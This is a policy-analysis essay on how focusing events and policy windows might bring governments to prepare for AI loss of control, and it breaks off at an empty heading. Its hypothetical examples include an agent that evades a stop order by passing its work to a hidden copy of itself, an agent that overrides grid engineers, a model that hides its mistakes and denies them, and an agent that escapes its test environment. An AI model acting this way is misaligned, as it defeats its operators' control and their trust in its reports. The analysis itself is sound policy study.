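# Focusing events and government preparedness for autonomous AI threats

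## How governments decide which threats to prepare for

A government's agenda is the short list of problems, out of the many it could work on, that its officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Agenda setting is the process by which problems reach that list. Political scientists who study this process have found that a problem often reaches the agenda after a shock, such as a flood, a reactor accident or a terrorist attack. They call such a shock a focusing event, meaning a sudden and uncommon event that does harm or reveals possible greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time.

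Emergency officials mostly plan for kinds of events that have already happened, because they can work from the death toll, the repair costs and the record of what went wrong. This is reasonable, but it leaves out dangers that have no precedent. AI systems acting on their own have never caused a disaster, so officials who wait for one before planning will have no plan for the first.

Researchers call this danger loss of control, meaning that AI systems act in ways their operators don't intend or can't stop. Suppose a small firm tells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using the firm's files and accounts) to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the firm's backups, which the owner never intended. The owner orders it to stop, but the deletions continue because the agent has already passed the work to a copy of itself on a rented server that the owner doesn't know about.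 Either the unintended deletion or the failure to stop when ordered would count as loss of control. A fraudster's use of an AI model to write fake invoices would not, because the model is doing what its operator wants. The serious concern is that the same kind of failure could occur in agents with access to banks, power grids or the computers of AI companies themselves. An incident in July 2026 involving the AI company OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gave officials a real case to consider, though it was well short of a disaster.

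### Scarce attention and the three agendas

Governments have to weigh threats that have not yet harmed anyone against problems that already have. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, Signé (2026) describes officials who are short of time, money and staff and who also face urgent requests, political disagreements and outside shocks. When they manage these competing demands badly, they use up resources on low-impact issues and leave critical ones unaddressed. A minister who spends a week on a hypothetical AI emergency has one less week for hospitals or floods and will have to explain that choice.

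"The agenda" can mean several different lists, and it matters which one a threat has reached. In *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, Cobb and Elder (1971) distinguished the systemic agenda, the issues that a political community thinks deserve attention, from the institutional agenda, the items that a particular official body is actively considering. The political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book on US federal policy underlies much of the later work, further distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects that officials are paying attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects on which they are about to decide something. Runaway AI could therefore get a year of newspaper coverage before any official works on it, and still be far from a decision once officials do.

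Public concern about a threat does not automatically put it on the government's agenda. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, observed that one body of research follows the public's agenda and another follows policymakers', with too little exchange between them. At least one study of AI connects the two. Schiff (2024), as summarised by Signé, compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Public attention to AI led policymakers' attention, but only where the discussion concerned the economy. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics. Loss of control fits neither category well, so the study does not settle how public alarm about it would affect policymakers, but it is a reason not to assume that strong alarm would be enough to influence them.

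Officials also have to agree on what kind of problem they face. Cobb and Elder argue that a policy problem depends partly on how people define it, and that the definition depends on beliefs and values as well as facts. Officials could classify the runaway deletion at the small firm as a software fault, a security breach or a loss of control, and their choice would determine which office handled it, if any did.

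### Preparing for a threat and regulating an industry

Governments divide work on nuclear safety between two sets of officials. One licenses reactors, inspects them and can shut them down. This work belongs to the regulatory agenda and aims mainly to make an accident less likely. The other draws evacuation zones, stores iodine tablets and rehearses what the police and hospitals will do after a release of radiation. This work belongs to the preparedness agenda, which consists of the threats for which a government assigns responsibility, writes plans, holds exercises and spends money in advance. Discussions of AI policy often blur the distinction between regulation, such as a law that makes companies test their models before release, and preparedness, such as deciding which agency telephones which data centre when an agent will not shut down.

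Regulation and preparedness also face different political obstacles. Regulation imposes costs on companies, which have lobbyists and good reasons to resist. Most preparedness costs fall on public budgets, and few people campaign for or against emergency rehearsals, so a preparedness proposal is more likely to be neglected than opposed. A government can prepare for an AI emergency even if it dislikes regulating AI, and it can regulate heavily without knowing who would be in charge during an emergency.

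The preparedness agenda is easier to observe than "concern" because it leaves written records. Some governments keep a risk register, which lists possible emergencies and estimates how likely and how damaging each would be. The United Kingdom publishes a version of its register. A response plan sets out who does what once an emergency begins. In an exercise, the people named in the plan act out an invented emergency, often around a table, to find out which parts of the plan fail. Budget lines and offices with a duty to keep the work going support these activities. A government can have some of these in place for a threat without having all of them.

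### The National Cyber Incident Response Plan

The existing US plan closest to one for autonomous AI threats covers cyber incidents. In 2014 Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to develop, maintain, update and exercise cyber incident response plans, and a 2016 presidential directive set the principles. The department then produced the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016). Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is now responsible for the plan. In the *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), CISA promised a finished revision by the end of 2024, but that December it issued a draft, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024). Public comment closed in February 2025, according to Matthews's Newsweek article *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, which still treats the update as a draft. No final version seems to have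 followed.

The plan divides the work into four lines of effort. CISA leads asset response, which means helping victims protect and restore their systems. The Department of Justice, mainly through the FBI, leads threat response, which covers investigating the attack, attributing it and disrupting whoever is behind it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. The affected organisation handles its own operations, and if it is a private company, the federal government typically stays out of that part. A White House group oversees policy, and in serious cases a temporary group coordinates the agencies' operations.

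How much of this system is activated depends on a six-level severity scale. The definitions below come from the annexes to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, the colours from Matthews, and the consequences from CISA's 2024 draft.

| Level | Definition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | Below the plan's threshold |
| 1, green (low) | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence | Below the plan's threshold |
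| 2, yellow (medium) | May affect one or more of these | Some of the plan's structures may come into use |
| 3, orange (high) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them | A "significant" incident, typically with the full plan in use |
| 4, red (severe) | Likely to have a significant impact on health or safety, security, foreign relations or civil liberties | As at level 3 |
| 5, black (emergency) | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the security of the national government or American lives | As at level 3 |

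Agencies in the White House group set the level by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. Under CISA's draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security can separately open a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund by declaring a significant incident, but only after finding that other available resources are likely to be insufficient. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. When the temporary coordinating group has managed an incident, the chair of the White House group must order a review and produce a report within 30 days, and agencies are to change their plans in light of it. Much of what agencies learn under the plan therefore depends on an incident having happened first, though they also learn from exercises.

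A sceptic of special planning for AI could argue that an agent that breaks into computers causes a cyber incident like any other, which governments already have the means to handle. On this view, a government that wrote a new plan for every novel cause would have many plans and no practice in using them. The argument has some merit. The official definition of a cyber incident covers any event on or through a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. It does not require a human attacker, so a runaway agent could qualify.

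CISA's draft plan does not mention AI, and parts of it would be hard to apply to an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. Its threat-response tasks include identifying the perpetrators so that police can pursue or prosecute them, but in such a case there may be no perpetrator. The company that built the agent knows most about how to stop it, yet it is not an attacker and may not be a victim. The closest role for it in the draft is as one of the "relevant product vendors" who help to write mitigation guidance. The severity scale is also a problem, because officials grade an incident by its possible effects on the country and do not consider what it reveals about future incidents. If an agent slipped out of a company's test environment and copied itself to an outside server, but did nothing else before engineers deleted it, the incident could reasonably rate level 1, below the threshold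 for the plan, even if it was the most alarming thing anyone had learned about AI that year.

CISA could still adapt the plan, but somebody has to decide to, and the agency's own place in AI policy is uncertain. Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) that the agency is absent from the task force, and experts told him this could hamper the group's work with critical infrastructure operators.

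### Six steps from mention to exercise

Saying that a threat is "on the agenda" can cover anything from a senator's remark to a funded office with a rehearsed plan. A scale of six steps, in rising order of commitment, separates these cases:

1. An official or legislator mentions the threat in public.
2. A legislature or official body holds a hearing on it.
3. The threat appears in an official document, such as a risk register, a plan or published guidance.
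4. The government gives responsibility for it to a named office.
5. That office receives money for the work.
6. Officials exercise the response.

The US government has taken most of the steps to prepare for cyber attacks on infrastructure. CISA's draft quotes the agency's then director, Jen Easterly, telling a House committee hearing in January 2024, before the harm had occurred, that Chinese hackers were "burrowing deep into our critical infrastructure" to be ready for destructive attacks in a crisis. The government also has a written plan, designated lead agencies and a recovery fund, though the fund can be used only after a declaration. The law requires CISA to run exercises to test the plan.

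A legal duty to hold exercises does not ensure that they happen, though, and the same draft shows how far practice can lag behind written plans. Eight years after the first plan, CISA's list of remaining work still included a process for scoring severity, instructions for setting up the coordinating group, designated staff and offices, training, and table-top exercises.

The steps need not come in order. A legislature can fund an office before anyone writes a plan, and an agency can run an exercise without a hearing. Still, the lower steps take little effort. A hearing takes a morning, while a budget line takes money from something else every year, and participants in an exercise risk failing in front of colleagues. Moving from the third step to the fourth and fifth is therefore better evidence of commitment than more speeches. Signé makes a related point about policy in general: governments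 do not always adopt policies that reach the agenda, or carry out the ones they adopt.

For loss of control, a step should count only when it concerns AI systems acting outside their operators' control. Money to stop criminals from using AI to hack, or to help ministries buy AI software, may be well spent, but it counts towards a different threat. By that rule, loss of control has already reached the third step in the United States. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CISA and the National Security Agency set out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Advice of this kind does not by itself give any office the responsibility or the money to respond.

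Can loss of control reach the remaining levels of the scale, which are a responsible office, a budget and a rehearsed response, before it has caused a disaster? If so, what could prompt governments to prepare in the absence of a disaster: a smaller incident, an official report, a law, an exercise, a hearing, or a warning from someone inside an AI company?

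## Focusing events: what makes a sudden event change the agenda

A small AI incident can put loss of control on a government's agenda only if officials respond to the danger an event reveals as well as to the damage it does. The standard definition of a focusing event allows for both. The political scientist Thomas Birkland wrote it for *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how Congress and the press reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Most of those events did a great deal of damage, so his results may not apply to an incident that did little.

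### Birkland's definition

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it loosely. It could mean a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Birkland wanted a version that he could measure. Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, quotes his definition in full, and it comes to five conditions:

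1. The event is sudden, so people who would rather keep the subject quiet have little time to prepare.
2. It is relatively rare.
3. It does harm, or it reveals the possibility of greater harm in future.
4. The harm, actual or possible, falls mainly on one definable place or "community of interest", such as the workers in an industry.
5. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and companies cannot settle the matter among themselves first.

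Concentrated harm helps explain why a plane crash gets more political attention than the same number of deaths spread over many car accidents. Rarity also matters, because people get used to repeated events. Birkland (2019) suggests in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that events may stop working as focusing events if they become frequent.

For AI, the wording about harm matters most. An event qualifies if someone can reasonably describe it as "revealing the possibility of potentially greater future harms", even if it hurt nobody. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, yet it is one of Birkland's main cases. An AI agent that got out of a company's test environment could qualify for the same reason, but someone would have to argue that it pointed to greater harm. Anyone can see the wrecked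 houses after a hurricane, whereas an escaped agent is alarming only to people who accept that its behavior shows what a more capable agent might do, and the company that built it may well dispute that.

Birkland calls events that meet his conditions *potential* focusing events. He describes his theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that a researcher cannot say how strongly an event focused attention until its effects have had time to appear. He has generally looked for those effects in the two years after the event.

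### From the event to official attention

When the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the political reaction followed the sequence that Birkland's theory describes, starting with news coverage. Broadcasters could send pictures from Alaska almost at once, and these showed oiled birds and sea mammals in a place Americans thought of as pristine wilderness. Birkland wonders whether the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, when broadcasters couldn't send pictures so quickly.

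Coverage gave interest groups a reason to mobilise. Environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often than before the spill, and they were more likely to name particular spills. They aimed to challenge defenders of existing policy by arguing that the accident proved the policy had failed. Oil industry representatives testified less often than before, and when they did, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the Exxon Valdez.

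Official attention came last. Normally, a small circle of specialists in agencies, committees and industry handles a subject like tanker safety, while hundreds of other circles handle other subjects. A large event can push the subject up to party leaders and the president, who can deal with only a few things at once. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill law for years before it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

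After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry was much readier to testify than the oil industry was after the Exxon Valdez spill. Its representatives told Congress that the accident was a success because the plant's redundant safety systems had prevented something worse. According to Birkland, they could do this because the politics of nuclear power were already polarised and there was no visible damage to contradict them. An AI company whose engineers caught an escaped agent in time would be in a similar position, and its claim of success might even be fair.

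Three Mile Island also shows that an event can get too much credit for a change. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials promoting nuclear power in the United States had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident, and that civilian nuclear power was by then effectively dead. Yet many people believe that the accident ended the industry's expansion.

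### Why earthquakes and hurricanes differ

In the book, Birkland asked which features of an event make people pay more attention to it. He compared attention with the number of deaths, the value of the damage and the number of people an event of that kind could affect. Lecture slides on the book, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, list three more factors in his model: media coverage, the number of participants in the discussion, and their attitude to existing policy.

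The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. The University at Albany's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy* reports that equal damage does not bring equal political reactions. The slides attribute this to there being more politics around earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers form an organised community with views on building codes and research, and they have something to propose when a large earthquake makes legislators ask what to do. Hurricanes have had no advocates of quite that kind, so discussion after a hurricane turns more readily to relief for the victims.

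Warnement points out that expert communities can keep wider interest groups from joining a discussion. Remedies for earthquakes, for example, tend to be so technical that discussion stays among scientists, while hurricanes mean more to the general public.

AI safety looks more like the earthquake case. It has a community of researchers with proposals ready, but most voters would struggle to follow them. After an incident, well-informed witnesses would probably testify at a hearing within weeks, though perhaps no one else would get involved. Many of these experts work for the companies whose systems would be under discussion, a conflict of interest that seismologists don't have.

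### Events without a precedent

Birkland's evidence comes from earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills, which recur, and this limits what it can show about a first AI disaster. He argues that an event informs a policy debate only if it reveals something new about causes or remedies. Another earthquake in a country used to them reveals little that specialists don't already know, whereas the first serious accident caused by an autonomous agent could reveal a great deal.

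Even so, events that seem unprecedented to the public are often familiar to specialists. In September 2001, aviation security experts did not regard rushing a cockpit as a new method of attack, and most of the security measures that Congress debated afterwards were already well-known proposals. The aftermath of the 2001 attacks and of American school shootings persuaded Birkland that his earlier assumption, that an event makes the causes of a problem clearer, was at best incomplete. He now expects an event to produce a burst of competing explanations, most of which people abandon as attention fades and the political drawbacks become apparent. After the Columbine shooting in 1999, for example, people blamed guns, video games, parents, communities and a lack of funding for prevention programmes.

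An AI accident would set off the same kind of dispute over blame. People could blame the developer's training methods, the customer who gave the agent too much access, a hacker who may have tampered with it, or the pressure to cut staff. Only the first explanation leads directly to planning for loss of control, and an organised group would have to keep arguing for it while other people promoted the rest.

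### COVID-19 and crises that last

The COVID-19 pandemic dominated the agenda in 2020, although it was not a focusing event by Birkland's strict definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, checked COVID-19 against each of his conditions. The pandemic was harmful, revealed further harm and was relatively rare. But it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is, it affected the whole world, and officials knew about it before the public did. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on 4 January, two days before the *New York Times* first reported the outbreak.

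DeLeo and colleagues also measured attention by counting mentions of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian flu and swine flu in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, which prints what members say on the floor of Congress. They related these counts to the number of human cases worldwide over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. The table gives their estimates of how attention changed when cases rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation).

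| Disease | Rise in quarterly cases | *Congressional Record* | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | About 1.7 million | Almost 70% more entries | Over 300% more stories |
| SARS | About 685 | 16% more | 32% more |
| Avian flu | About 8 | 32% more | No clear effect |

These percentages probably understate the largest effects. The researchers read them directly from the model's coefficients, but a coefficient in this type of model normally represents a change in the logarithm of the count. When converted, the COVID-19 figures become roughly a doubling in Congress and a thirtyfold rise in the newspaper. The order of the diseases stays the same.

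The avian flu result is the most relevant to AI. Eight more cases of a disease that was infecting people on other continents was associated with a rise of about a third in congressional attention, without any clear rise in newspaper coverage. Members of Congress were worried about what would happen if the virus began to spread easily between people, since the number already ill cannot explain the rise. This is a correlation, and other events in those years may have contributed, but it is good evidence that legislators can respond to revealed danger when actual harm is tiny. It also suggests that they can do so without a media storm, which Birkland's usual sequence would not predict.

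DeLeo and colleagues place sudden events and slowly changing indicators (regular measurements such as case counts) on a continuum. They sort crises by how quickly the indicators rise and how long the crisis lasts. SARS developed quickly in 2003 and ended soon, like most classic focusing events. COVID-19 also developed quickly but lasted longer, and it opened several opportunities for new policy. Small Ebola outbreaks in Africa developed slowly and did not last, and American policymakers mostly ignored them. Avian flu developed slowly and lasted for years, which gave governments time to prepare.

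Focusing events may also be losing some of their power. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches about 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Public interest fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The proposed explanation is that information overload, misinformation and political polarisation have dulled people's reactions. Six storms per period is a small sample, and searches measure public curiosity, which may not match officials' attention. If the finding holds, though, an AI incident today would need to be more striking than one in 2015 to attract the same attention.

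### Warning shots

People who work on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic, and some have set out what a successful one would require. It has to be likely enough to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It should be visceral, so that people feel it rather than merely read about it. It should also be sudden and contradict what its audience believed. People must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly. It must produce a backlash against further AI development, and someone credible must have a response ready.

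This list only partly overlaps with Birkland's. Both include suddenness, and his condition about harm partly matches "visceral", although he also includes events that only reveal a danger. Timeliness has no equivalent in his work, because earthquakes recur and a legislature that fails to learn from one can learn from the next. With AI, there may be a point after which no response would help. Attribution was hardly an issue for him either, since people don't dispute whether an event was an earthquake. The need for a ready response is part of Kingdon's account of how problems and proposals come together.

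The warning-shot criteria omit Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of an event at the same time. This omission is important because AI companies usually know about an incident in their own systems before anyone else. They can investigate it, choose how to describe it and decide when to publish.

The demand for a backlash makes sense for people who want to halt the development of more powerful AI, because an event that led governments to strengthen their defences but let development continue would not achieve their goal. That response would be enough for the preparedness agenda, which does not depend on restricting the industry. The pessimism of some AI safety researchers about warning shots therefore applies only in part to preparedness.

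### Three hypothetical AI events

Three hypothetical cases show when the conditions are easy or hard to meet. In the first, evaluators at an AI company find that a new model hides its mistakes from the people checking its work and denies it when asked. In the second, an agent that manages a regional power grid disconnects several substations and overrides the engineers who try to reconnect them, leaving two million people without electricity for two days in January. In the third, a country's banks and ministries hand a growing share of their decisions to AI agents over several years, until they have no staff who could take the work back.

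| Condition | Deception in a laboratory test | Power cut | Slow loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Partly, as the company picks the publication date | Yes | No |
| Rare | Less so with each published result | Yes | No |
| Harmful or revealing | Reveals only | Both | Reveals, if anyone measures it |
| Concentrated | No | Yes, in one region | No |
| Known to all at once | No, the company knows first | The power cut, yes; its cause, perhaps not | No, and perhaps nobody notices |
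| Attributed to AI | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The laboratory test does poorly, and Birkland would probably not call it an event, since he excludes things that the main parties can plan in advance. Yet such tests may persuade some people more than a disaster would. In a forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, sceptics about AI risk put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They expected to raise this to 1% if an evaluation group found an AI system that could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. These were predictions about their own future opinions, and ministers may react more strongly to deaths than forecasters do.

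The power cut meets all of Birkland's conditions, but it might not put AI on the agenda. Everyone would know within minutes that the power was out, but investigators might need weeks to work out what the agent had done. By then ministers could have treated it as a grid failure and assigned it to the energy department. The event's effect on daily life would matter more than its technical novelty. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. A ransomware attack in 2021 never reached the control systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became directly involved.

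The slow loss of oversight fails almost every test for a focusing event, and it may be the most dangerous of the three because it doesn't happen on any particular day. It resembles avian flu more than an earthquake. A government could still respond, but somebody would have to keep a count that could be reported, such as the share of consequential decisions that no human reviews or the number of organisations that could work for a week without their AI agents. The attention paid to milestones such as the hundred-thousandth COVID-19 case suggests that reaching a round number can sometimes serve as a focusing event.

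In 2026 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) asked a panel in Dublin which shock governments would be unable to ignore. The panellists came from Ireland's communications regulator, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that they focused on AI-enabled cyber incidents, harm to children, and failures of critical infrastructure, especially in finance. The moderator, Simon MacDougall, said that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation, and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also matter.

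Gill Whitehead of Oxford thought that society's very low tolerance for harm to children would lead to regulation if incidents continued. Andrew Strait of the AI Security Institute warned that the causes of such harm are hard to prove, and recalled that action on social media had to wait for whistleblowers and companies' internal studies. Harm to children is therefore a powerful subject, but it may never produce a single sudden event. The panel treated a financial failure as the least emotive of the three, but it could happen extremely fast. Whitehead pointed to Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed within 48 hours in 2023, even though AI was not involved.

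Loss of control was not one of the panel's three shocks, though an infrastructure failure could involve it. Strait came closest to discussing it when he described hidden dependence on AI gradually eroding an organisation's oversight and resilience, which is almost the same as the third hypothetical case. The panel was also discussing what would lead to regulation, and regulation does not necessarily improve preparedness.

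### The charge of circularity

A logical objection to the idea of a warning shot is that it can be circular. One proposed definition counts a warning shot as convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards. That makes it true by definition that convincing warning shots change minds, so no event could be a counterexample. The theory of focusing events can be circular in the same way. If a researcher calls an event "focusing" because Congress paid attention to it, the attention cannot also count as the event's effect. Birkland acknowledges a related problem, that scholars tend to study disaster-prone fields and so may be choosing their cases by the outcome they want to explain.

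Researchers can avoid circularity by fixing the criteria before an event and measuring attention after it. They can record within days whether the event was sudden, how many people it affected and who knew first, before anyone knows what Congress will do. They then count hearings, bills and news stories over the next two years, including for events that met the conditions but had little effect on the agenda. Results gathered this way can contradict the theory, and some do. COVID-19 failed three of Birkland's five conditions but still took over the agenda. The theory is therefore not circular, but his conditions do not reliably identify what an event needs to get attention.

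This answer works less well for warning shots, because "visceral", "unexpected" and "backlash" all describe how an audience reacts. A researcher could substitute things that are observable at the time, such as how many homes lost power or whether there is video. The best way to judge "unexpected" is to ask beforehand. Some people in AI safety have suggested agreeing with politicians and military leaders in advance on which demonstration would convince them that action was needed. An official could still back out, but the earlier answer would be on record.

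Measures of attention to loss of control should include the six steps from a public mention to a rehearsed response. Under Birkland's two-year rule, no one can fully judge the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident until July 2028.

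## Policy windows: how problems, proposals and politics combine

An event can draw officials' attention to a problem without giving them a way to solve it. If an AI agent caused a power cut, a minister might want to act within the week but find that nobody has written a plan, or that the finance ministry won't pay for the one that exists. Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, is about this gap between attention and action. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people who worked on US federal policy, mainly in health and transport. He concluded that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, and that this depends partly on luck. He pictured them as three streams that mostly flow separately, and political scientists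 now call his theory the multiple streams framework.

He took the idea from a 1972 model of how universities and similar organisations make decisions. In that model, a decision is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and answers they happen to have. Signé quotes its description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". This is fairly good news for anyone who wants governments to prepare for loss of control, because it means that people can write an emergency plan before there is an emergency.

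### What moves each stream

The problem stream contains the conditions that policymakers think need action. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write in *From policy theory to application* that a condition enters this stream when an indicator changes, a focusing event occurs, or officials get feedback that an existing programme is not working. They use "focusing event" in Kingdon's loose sense, which includes even symbols such as Knut, a polar bear born in the Berlin zoo who came to represent global warming. Somebody also has to persuade policymakers that the condition is a problem. For loss of control, the indicator might be the share of AI agents that ignore a shutdown command in tests. The feedback might be an inspector's finding that nobody named in the cyber plan knew whom to call at an AI company.

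Even a major event may not hold attention for long. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) cite Kingdon's view that on a crowded agenda an event needs to reinforce a worry "already in the back of people's minds". They add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution exists.

Remedies come from the policy stream, where civil servants, committee staff, academics and interest groups circulate and revise proposals, sometimes for years. Kingdon called this process "softening up". A proposal survives if it is technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, and has a reasonable chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. For example, someone might propose that a government office should be able to switch off any AI model in the country. Engineers would point out that copies may be running abroad,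 lawyers would object to the breadth of the power, and the treasury would ask about compensation. After two years, the proposal might be narrowed to something that could pass, such as a duty on large data centres to answer an emergency call and isolate a named customer's machines.

The politics stream consists of the national mood, the activity of interest groups, and the people who hold power in government and parliament. Policymakers respond to the mood as they perceive it, and Zohlnhöfer's study of German labour market reforms found that key politicians had misjudged it. Herweg and colleagues give most weight to government and parliament, since those bodies have to adopt the proposal. In their account, a proposal doesn't need a majority at the agenda-setting stage, but it does need at least one influential politician who actively supports it and will try to build a majority.

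### How a window opens and closes

A policy window is a short period in which advocates have a good chance of getting their proposal adopted or their problem noticed. Policy entrepreneurs, the people or groups who put time, money and reputation into a proposal, use this period to try to join the three streams of problems, proposals and politics. Their work is mostly unglamorous and includes circulating papers, testifying, having lunch with influential people and waiting. Some take larger risks. As mayor of London, for example, Ken Livingstone tied his re-election to the success of the congestion charge.

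Windows can open in the problem stream or the politics stream. Zahariadis argues, in a passage Hudson reproduces on a research blog, that the stream in which a window opens affects how people match problems with solutions. If it opens in the problem stream, people start from a problem and look for a solution, which Zahariadis calls "consequential" coupling. He calls the pattern in the politics stream "doctrinal" coupling, because people start from a solution they already like.

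| | Problem window | Political window |
|---|---|---|
| What opens it | An event, a worsening indicator or bad feedback | An election, a new minister or a change in the national mood |
| Starting point | A problem that politicians feel they must address | A proposal or doctrine that the people in power favour |
| What an entrepreneur has to supply | A proposal that is ready to use | A problem that the proposal would solve |
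| AI example | An agent disables part of a power grid and ministers ask for an emergency plan | A government elected to strengthen national resilience looks for gaps in its plans |

Herweg and colleagues argue that a problem window opens only if policymakers consider the problem relevant, and that they are much more likely to do so if it threatens their re-election. Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany had promised to reduce unemployment to a specific number, but took up the issue only about half a year before the next election. Loss of control over AI has rarely, if ever, threatened anyone's re-election, which is a reason to take political windows seriously. An advocate of AI emergency planning might do better to approach a new minister who cares about resilience, or to use the annual budget, than to wait for an accident. The advocate would need to justify the same plan differently in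 each case.

Policy windows close for several reasons. In its summary of Kingdon's book, the campaigners' website Commons Library lists the passing of the crisis, a change of key personnel, the failure of any single proposal to win out, and a belief that the effort is going nowhere. A window also closes when the problem seems to have been fixed, and announcing a task force may be enough to give that impression even if the task force does nothing.

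### Criticisms of the framework

Kingdon's vocabulary is easy to apply after the fact, because a researcher can explain any policy change, or the lack of one, by saying that the streams met or failed to meet. Cairney and Zahariadis warned that the framework could become a "deus ex machina" in such explanations. Scholars have also used its terms inconsistently. Herweg and Zahariadis reviewed studies that applied the framework to the European Union and found that each defined the politics stream differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

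Defenders have replied with conditions that researchers can check. Herweg and colleagues propose that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. The problem stream is ready when someone has persuaded policymakers that a condition needs attention, the policy stream when at least one proposal meets the survival criteria, and the politics stream when an influential politician is working for the proposal. They also want researchers to study windows that opened but led to no change. If all the conditions held for an AI emergency plan and it never reached the agenda, the case would count against Kingdon, but only weakly, because Herweg and colleagues claim only that change becomes more likely.

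Another objection is that Kingdon built the framework on US federal politics, where power is unusually fragmented. Cairney and Zahariadis answer that its basic assumptions hold anywhere, since policymakers in every country have limited time, incomplete information and more than one way to understand a problem. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, covering 66 countries. These figures show that it is popular, which is compatible with the first criticism. Zahariadis's comparison of privatisation in Britain, France and Germany is better evidence that the framework applies outside the US, because he found the same basic process in countries where the problem, the available solutions and the political motives all differed.

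### How AI first reached the US federal agenda

US agencies were writing about AI policy well before ChatGPT. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used the multiple streams framework to examine what they wrote. He started with 66 strategic documents from 2016 to 2020 listed on the federal government's AI website. He dropped one duplicate and two that barely discussed AI, which left 63 documents totaling about 2,300 pages. He then coded more than 4,100 paragraphs, marking every reference to a problem, a solution, an indicator or a focusing event.

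He divided the focusing events into two groups. "Traditional" events involved technical advances, military and geopolitical developments, adoption by industry and government, games, and experts' concerns. "Transformative" events were scandals, disasters and protests.

| | Traditional | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Share of focusing events | Nearly 96% | About 4% |
| Documents with at least one such event | 40 | 10 |
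| Share of indicators | 84% | 16% |
| Documents with at least one such indicator | 31 | 13 |

Schiff recorded only 274 references to focusing events, compared with 4,689 to policy problems. The agencies could have cited harmful events such as self-driving car crashes, wrongful arrests and biased facial recognition, but they cited very few. Schiff also defined focusing events more broadly than Birkland, so the number that meet Birkland's definition must be even smaller.

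The most common "problem" in the documents was the need to realise AI's benefits. Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 but was the dominant theme in only 12, while innovation dominated 40. Schiff suggests that broad ethical aims often failed to become specific proposals because they were not technically feasible or clashed with prevailing values, both of which Kingdon says make a proposal less likely to survive. Value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, is the category closest to loss of control. That category, along with fairness, inequality, human rights and vulnerable groups, made up only about 16% of references to problems.

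Schiff did all the coding himself, so we don't know whether another reader would have classified the paragraphs the same way. The documents come mostly from the executive branch, and he acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without appearing in them. Still, the pattern is lopsided enough that moderate coding errors wouldn't reverse it. AI reached the federal agenda without a disaster, but mainly as an economic opportunity and a contest with other countries. Agencies that see a technology that way have little reason to write emergency plans for it.

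### The 2023 window

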